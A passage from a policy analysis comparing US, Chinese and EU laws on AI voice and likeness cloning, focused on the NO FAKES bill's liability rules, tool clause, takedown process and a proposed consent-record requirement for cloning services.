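| Removal | Platforms that host users' posts | After a complaint | The US TAKE IT DOWN Act | None |

### Liability for publishing a clone

Tennessee's ELVIS Act has been in effect since July 2024 and protects any individual, not just musicians, according to Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act* (2026). A person is liable for making someone's voice or likeness public while knowing that the individual hadn't authorised it. The act's definition of a voice includes a simulation, so a Tennessee court doesn't have to decide whether a clone is the singer's own voice, which the Midler case left open.

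The NO FAKES bill, S. 4591, would create a similar right across the United States, allowing everyone to authorise digital replicas of their own voice and visual likeness. It defines digital replicas as new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representations that are readily identifiable as a particular person. The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote parts of the bill in June 2026, and Congress published the amended text on 24 June.

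This would help people whom the right of publicity doesn't protect. Suppose a former pupil clones a schoolteacher's voice from her podcast and posts a clip in which she seems to insult her class. She would have no claim under New York's Civil Rights Law because the clip advertises nothing. Under the bill, she could sue within three years of when she discovered the clip or should have discovered it. But the bill applies only to clones that someone makes public, so it probably wouldn't cover a single phone call to her father in her cloned voice, though it probably would cover a robocall to thousands of voters.

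She would also have to show that the pupil knew the clone was unauthorised or wilfully avoided finding out. That would be easy here, but harder against a publisher that bought a narration from a studio and saw a convincing forged licence. A publisher that isn't an online service can also avoid liability by removing the clone as soon as feasible after learning it is unauthorised. A consent record would therefore help a business show good faith, but the bill doesn't require a publisher to have one.

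The bill sets conditions for a valid licence, and the committee tightened one of them. A living adult subject would now have to sign personally, and an agent's signature would no longer be enough.

The bill's limited defence for accidental resemblance matters for voices that users create from a written description. It applies only if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the person either isn't publicly known or has a voice or likeness without commercial value. It wouldn't cover a voice that resembled a well-known broadcaster's, so the company would have to rely on not having known about the resemblance. The bill also rules out disclaimers such as "made with AI" as a defence.

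The subject could recover their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, or these fixed sums if they are larger:

| Defendant | For publishing a clone | For supplying a prohibited tool |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product |
| A company that isn't an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
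| An online service that didn't | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product |

A platform that ignored the takedown rules would reach the $750,000 limit after 150 displays of one video. Courts could add punitive damages for wilful violations. A subject who won would also recover reasonable legal fees, which would make smaller claims more practical than under California's $750 minimum.

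### What the tool clause covers

The bill would also make some suppliers of cloning tools liable. A product is prohibited if any one of these is true:

- Its primary design is to produce replicas of a "specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation.
- It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that.
- The supplier promotes it for that purpose, or knowingly works with someone who does.

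US copyright law uses a similar three-part test for devices that break digital locks. That test lets courts act against a product built for abuse without banning every product that someone could abuse. The clause here is much narrower because it includes the phrase "specifically identified".

| Product | Probably prohibited? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A website selling an unauthorised clone of a named singer | Yes | It exists to copy her |
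| An add-on file trained on one woman's face without her consent | Yes | It exists to copy her |
| A hosted service that clones any uploaded clip | No | It isn't designed around anyone in particular |
| An open-weight model that clones any clip | No | The same |
| A general service that advertises itself as a way to clone a named actor without asking | Yes | The supplier promotes it for that purpose |
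| One unauthorised voice in a large library of ready-made voices | Unclear | The result depends on whether the "product" is the voice or the library |

The last row roughly matches what Paul Lehrman alleges in his suit against Lovo. The product copies one identifiable man if it is "Kyle Snow", the synthetic voice that Lovo built from Lehrman's recordings, but it mostly does other things if it is Lovo's whole subscription. The bill wouldn't help Lehrman's existing suit anyway, because it would apply only to conduct after enactment.

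For a general cloning service, the more important provision is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. A company would not be directly or indirectly liable for customers' unauthorised clones merely because it supplied the cloning product, unless the product itself breaks the tool clause. A service that only asks customers to tick a box would therefore get the same protection as one that requires a live reading and speaker matching. The bill would punish a fraudster who posts a clone, but it would give the service that made the clone little reason to check for consent.

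A subject's lawyer could argue that a customer "specifically identifies" someone by uploading their voice, and that the service's main commercial use is unauthorised cloning. This might work against a service whose records show that most of its customers clone celebrities. It would be difficult to argue against ElevenLabs or Microsoft, which have many customers with permission. A consent check would help a service defend itself, so the clause gives services a weak incentive to add one.

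The publisher of an open-weight model would face even less legal risk. ZONOS3-Mini can clone anybody, so publishing its weights would be lawful under the bill even if thousands of people misused it. But someone who trained the model on one woman without her consent and posted the resulting file would be liable. The tool clause could therefore do much more to limit the tens of thousands of add-on files that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai than to limit the models those files depend on.

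Lawmakers have good reason to protect general tools from liability, because a patient, a narrator and a fraudster can all use the same model, and developers who are liable for every misuse might withdraw it from all of them. But lawmakers could limit that protection to services that check for consent, just as the bill protects only platforms that respond to complaints.

Tennessee's tool clause is probably broader. It applies when a tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation, and it doesn't use the phrase "specifically identified". A subject could argue that a cloning service with no consent check has that function. The service would reply that most of its customers clone themselves or have permission. Consent records would make this much easier to prove, so the Tennessee wording gives a service that doesn't check consent more reason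 to start.

### How the takedown process would work

Most subjects want a clone removed quickly and don't want to sue anyone. The bill's takedown process has six steps:

1. The subject sends a signed notice to the agent that the platform has registered with the US Copyright Office. The notice identifies the clone and its location, and states a good-faith belief that it is unauthorised and that no exception applies.
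2. The platform removes the clone as soon as it is feasible. The bill sets no deadline in hours.
3. Platforms built around users' uploads also remove later uploads that match the clone's digital fingerprint, an identifier for that particular file.
4. The platform tells both the subject and the uploader.
5. The uploader can send a counter-notice explaining why the clone is lawful. It needs a handwritten signature witnessed in person by a notary, and the uploader must accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.
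6. The platform can restore the clone after at least 14 days, unless the subject has sued.

According to a law firm's summary, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026), the content is restored if nobody sues within 14 days. The amended text is less favorable to the uploader, because its restoration rules apply only if the platform "opts to replace" the material. US copyright law doesn't require a counter-notice to be notarized, and it gives platforms a legal reason to restore the material. A comedian who receives a bad complaint about a cloned politician would therefore have a harder time under the bill than under copyright law. Anyone who knowingly made a false statement in a notice or counter-notice would owe at least $25,000, which gives the comedian some leverage.

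The fingerprint rule also has gaps. Platforms can choose their own technique, and with a simple cryptographic hash, changing one pixel produces a different fingerprint. The rule covers recordings and images but not tools. If someone posts an add-on file trained on a woman's face, she can have that file removed, but she would need to send another notice if somebody uploads it again.

The bill expressly imposes no general duty to look for clones, but it does let subjects find out who posted one. If a subject's paperwork was complete, a court clerk would have to issue a subpoena, an order to hand over identifying information, without a judge needing to look at the evidence first. That would help a schoolteacher find the anonymous pupil, but an easily offended official could use the same process to unmask a critic.

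### What would happen to state law

The bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs. But state laws that covered digital replicas or the tools for making them on 2 January 2025 would survive, as would state laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. These exceptions would preserve much of the existing patchwork, although Fenwick describes the bill as largely replacing it. Donaldson gives Tennessee's ELVIS Act as an example of a law that would survive, so a national service would still have to consider its broader tool clause.

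The bill could have a larger effect on laws that states haven't written yet. Suppose Ohio wanted to let residents sue any service that cloned them without checking for consent. Because the bill preserves only tool laws that existed on 2 January 2025, a company would argue that Ohio's law came too late, at least for clones in expressive works. A licensing rule enforced by Ohio's attorney general might have a better chance of surviving, since the bill overrides a "cause of action" for protecting someone's voice and likeness, and a licensing rule isn't obviously one.

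The White House has sought a much wider limit on state AI law. In June 2026 it was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for passing the NO FAKES bill, a children's online safety bill and federal age verification, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). Such a deal could leave the country with a federal law that doesn't require consent checks, while preventing states from requiring them.

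### The bill's progress and the argument over speech

The 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act followed a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025 (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Senators Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) and Chris Coons (D-Delaware) lead it in the Senate, and the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. Its supporters include Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms (S&P Global, 2026). The bill's safe harbour for general tools may help explain the technology firms' support.

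On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the formal vote but lets any senator block the bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, although he had voted for it in committee. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he said the bill wasn't ready and asked whether it could cover satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Coons replied that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce a fifth version.

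A senator's objection doesn't always stop a bill. Senator Cory Booker objected when Cruz asked for unanimous consent for his own TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*, but the bill later became law.

Cruz's examples are probably safe under the bill's exceptions, which cover news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, and fleeting or negligible uses, unless the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, raises the more serious criticism that these exceptions form a closed list, which leaves other speech unprotected by the bill. For example, a fan might post a birthday song for her sister in a cloned pop star's voice. The song isn't news, criticism or parody, so she would apparently need the singer's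 permission, even though she earns nothing from it. The First Amendment might still protect her, but she would have to argue that in court.

Before the 2026 revision, FIRE, a free speech organisation, argued more broadly that a broad property right goes too far, since the law can already punish AI-generated expression that amounts to fraud or defamation. This argument is persuasive for the birthday song but doesn't deal with every harm. A clone can use a private person's voice to praise a cause she hates without defrauding anybody, and a court might not find that the praise damaged her reputation.

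Critics also worry that platforms will remove clips too readily. EFF, a digital rights group, signed a June 2026 letter warning of a "heckler's veto", in which anyone who dislikes a clip can get it removed by complaining. A platform that hosts millions of clips has little reason to study one parody when removing it costs nothing and wrongly leaving it up could cost $25,000 or more. Under the amended text, if a platform reasonably believes that a clip isn't a digital replica, the clip's subject can recover only actual damages. The text gives no similar protection to a platform that reasonably believes a realistic clone is satire, a judgement platforms would often have to make.

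The sponsors have answered some of these objections. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, points to the speech exceptions, the new counter-notice procedure and an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions. Blackburn told the Senate that the bill would not threaten free speech and described it as a way to fight online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. The counter-notice is an improvement, but the notary requirement and the platform's discretion make it less useful. In *SIIA Written Testimony*, Mohr, speaking for the software industry's trade association, supports a federal right over digital replicas but thinks the bill's details still need work.

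Some critics think the bill protects subjects too little. In a letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups warned that ordinary people and performers could lose control over rights they already have. The amended text partly addresses this concern by preventing a living person's right from passing to someone else, including through bankruptcy, but a subject could still sign a bad licence.

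Lawmakers could answer much of the speech objection by removing the notary requirement, adding an exception for non-commercial uses that don't mislead anyone, and protecting reasonable judgements about satire. None of these changes would weaken a claim against the pupil who posted the fake insult.

### China's duty on the service

China's rules on deep synthesis, its term for AI-generated or AI-edited media, took effect in January 2023. They come closer than the American proposals to requiring consent before cloning. Article 14 applies to services that let users edit faces or voices, and to organisations that supply the technology behind those services. Both must prompt the user to notify the person being edited and get that person's separate consent. In Chinese data protection law, separate consent means agreement to the particular use, which can't be bundled with general terms.

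Article 14 requires the service to prompt the user, so a notice beside the upload button telling customers to get consent would seem to satisfy the text. The article doesn't tell the service to collect a recording, compare voices or keep proof. As written, it requires something close to an attestation.

The rules also require services to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number or identity document, and to keep logs. A fraudster would therefore be much easier to find than the 4chan users who misused ElevenLabs, but a satirist or dissident can't use a Chinese service anonymously either. Services that offer tools for generating or editing faces and voices must also carry out security assessments and label synthetic media that could mislead the public.

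Chinese courts have dealt with consent more directly under the country's Civil Code, which protects a person's voice. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose audiobook recordings had been used to build a synthetic voice. It held that owning the copyright in her recordings did not give the owner permission to make an AI version of her voice, and awarded her 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) in damages. The case resembles Lehrman's, and the judgment gives Chinese companies a reason to get real consent, which the deep synthesis rules don't give them.

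A rule like China's could do more if it required the service to verify consent rather than just mention it. Microsoft and Speechify already match the speaker's voice before creating a clone, so regulators couldn't easily dismiss verification as technically impossible.

### Labels and removal in Europe and the United States

Article 50 of the EU AI Act aims to prevent deception and doesn't require consent from the person depicted. Developers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. An organisation that uses such a system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, though the requirements are lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt from this disclosure requirement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is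 higher.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks that Article 50 requires. The delay wouldn't affect consent, because a company could comply fully with the article while cloning people who had refused. Data protection law and national rules on likeness would have to prevent that. Under the NO FAKES bill, by contrast, labelling a clone would be no defence if the subject hadn't agreed.

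Article 50 of the AI Act applies to open-weight models, which the Act often exempts from other requirements. The publisher of a downloadable speech generator must therefore ensure that its output is marked. A user may be able to delete the step that adds the mark, as with Chatterbox's watermark.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending the country's Copyright Act to let people object when somebody shared a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent. The protection would last for 50 years after death, with an exception for parody and satire. Like the NO FAKES bill, the proposal concerned sharing, so a cloning service would not have had to check anything before making the imitation.

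The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is much narrower. It criminalises knowingly publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This deadline is stricter than anything in the NO FAKES bill, but it is easier to justify because recognising a sexual image usually takes a moderator less thought than recognising parody.

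It doesn't cover cloned voices. It also wouldn't cover many of the images that Grok produced, because the definition of an intimate image generally requires nudity or sexual conduct, and a picture of a woman in a bikini may show neither. It doesn't require the image generator to refuse the request, so a woman would have to find the picture and report it, possibly after her colleagues had seen it.

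### What the Federal Trade Commission can already do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, may already be able to act against a careless service under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

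Consumer Reports argued after its 2025 tests that this power already covers companies that sell cloning without reasonable safeguards. The second part of the definition fits well, since a subject can't avoid injury by reading the terms of a service she has never heard of. The third fits too, because a service can add a spoken check and still serve almost all its honest customers. The first is harder to prove because the company would reply that the fraudster caused the injury. The FTC would therefore need evidence that clones from that service had caused harm.

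The agency has used Section 5 in a comparable way. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards, leading staff to treat innocent customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years. Unlike a cloning service, which supplies a tool to others, Rite Aid ran the system itself.

In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service whose review tool let customers generate detailed product reviews with false content. Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the tool. In December 2025, under new leadership, the Commission withdrew the order, concluding that the original complaint hadn't met the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. A voice- or face-cloning company could cite that decision in its defence.

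Deception is a simpler theory. If a service advertises that every clone requires verified consent, but its software accepts a typed name as proof, the FTC can act on the false promise without proving that anyone made a harmful clone. But a company can avoid such a case by making no promises about consent.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, though it can seek penalties if the company breaks a later order. If it makes a specific rule, it can seek penalties for a first violation of that rule. In February 2024 it proposed extending its rule against impersonating businesses and governments to cover impersonating individuals. It also suggested making suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use their products for impersonation. A service that didn't check for consent and had received many fraud complaints would find it hard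 to deny having reason to know. That standard would put more pressure on general cloning services than the tool clause in the NO FAKES bill.

### What a consent-record rule could contain

None of these laws requires what the better services already do voluntarily, which is to get evidence of consent before making the clone and keep it. A rule that did so might have these elements:

| Element | Possible requirement |
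|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who offers cloning to other people, including a website that runs a downloaded model |
| Permission | A signed agreement that names the subject and customer and sets out the uses and end date |
| Check | A statement made for this request, matched to the voice or face in the clone |
| Alternative route | Human review for people who can't speak or whom the software keeps rejecting |
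| Record | The agreement, the time and the result of the check, protected against later editing |
| Retention | Records kept for three years after the last authorised use, with voice and face measurements deleted after the comparison |
| Subject's access | A free copy of the record and a way to withdraw |
| Oversight | Inspections, and published error rates for different groups of speakers |

The service could protect the record against editing by computing a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signing it with a secret key. If Helen Price later disputed a consent recording, a court could confirm that the file was the one the service had received. The service could also delete the recording to comply with a biometric law and leave the copy with Helen, because the stored hash would show whether her copy matched the original. A forged recording would get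 a valid signature too, so the rule would still depend on how well the service checked that the voice was genuine.

For that reason, the law should set a standard of performance and leave the technique to a regulator. A statute passed in 2023 might have required a fixed phrase, which software can now fake in seconds. The regulator could hire testers to attempt a few hundred forgeries on each large service every year and publish how many succeeded. The law would also need to permit the voice comparison. Otherwise, an Illinois service that followed the law could be sued under BIPA, the state's biometric privacy statute.

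Requiring proof of consent before cloning raises a harder speech problem than a takedown rule does, because it blocks satire before anyone can judge it. A politician won't read a consent phrase for a comedian who plans to mock him. The rule could allow clones of public officials for declared satire if the cloning service's staff approve the request and the output carries a spoken label. The service would then decide what counts as satire, so some comedians would use an open-weight model at home instead. The rule could reasonably exempt home use, since whoever publishes the result can still be liable for it.

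Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so small developers pay more per clone. Suppose that legal advice, security and inspections cost a service $50,000 a year. A company that makes 6,000 clones would pay about $8.33 for each, while one that makes six million would pay less than a cent. The law should exempt small services from annual inspections but not from the consent check, because fraudsters would move to services that didn't have to check. It should also provide a standard consent form and free checking software. Hugging Face's consent gate shows that the basic software needn't be expensive, though it would need speaker matching and tests against fakes.

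The publisher of an open-weight model can't verify the consent of people it never deals with, so making it responsible for every clone would amount to banning open-weight cloning models. The law could instead require publishers to include a working consent check that is on by default. Users could remove the check, but offering the altered model to the public would be illegal. Regulators would then have to monitor a few thousand websites and apps instead of every laptop.

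A US court can order a foreign website to check consent, but a company with no American staff or assets may ignore the order. A consent law could let a regulator notify app stores, payment firms and hosting companies, which would then have to stop supporting the service. It could also require businesses that publish clones in the United States to hold a consent record, wherever they made the clone. An advertiser in Ohio that used a foreign service with careless consent checks would still need proof that the speaker had agreed. Neither measure would do much about a fraudster who clones a voice on a foreign website for one phone call, since he has no reason to keep records and the call leaves nothing for a platform to remove.
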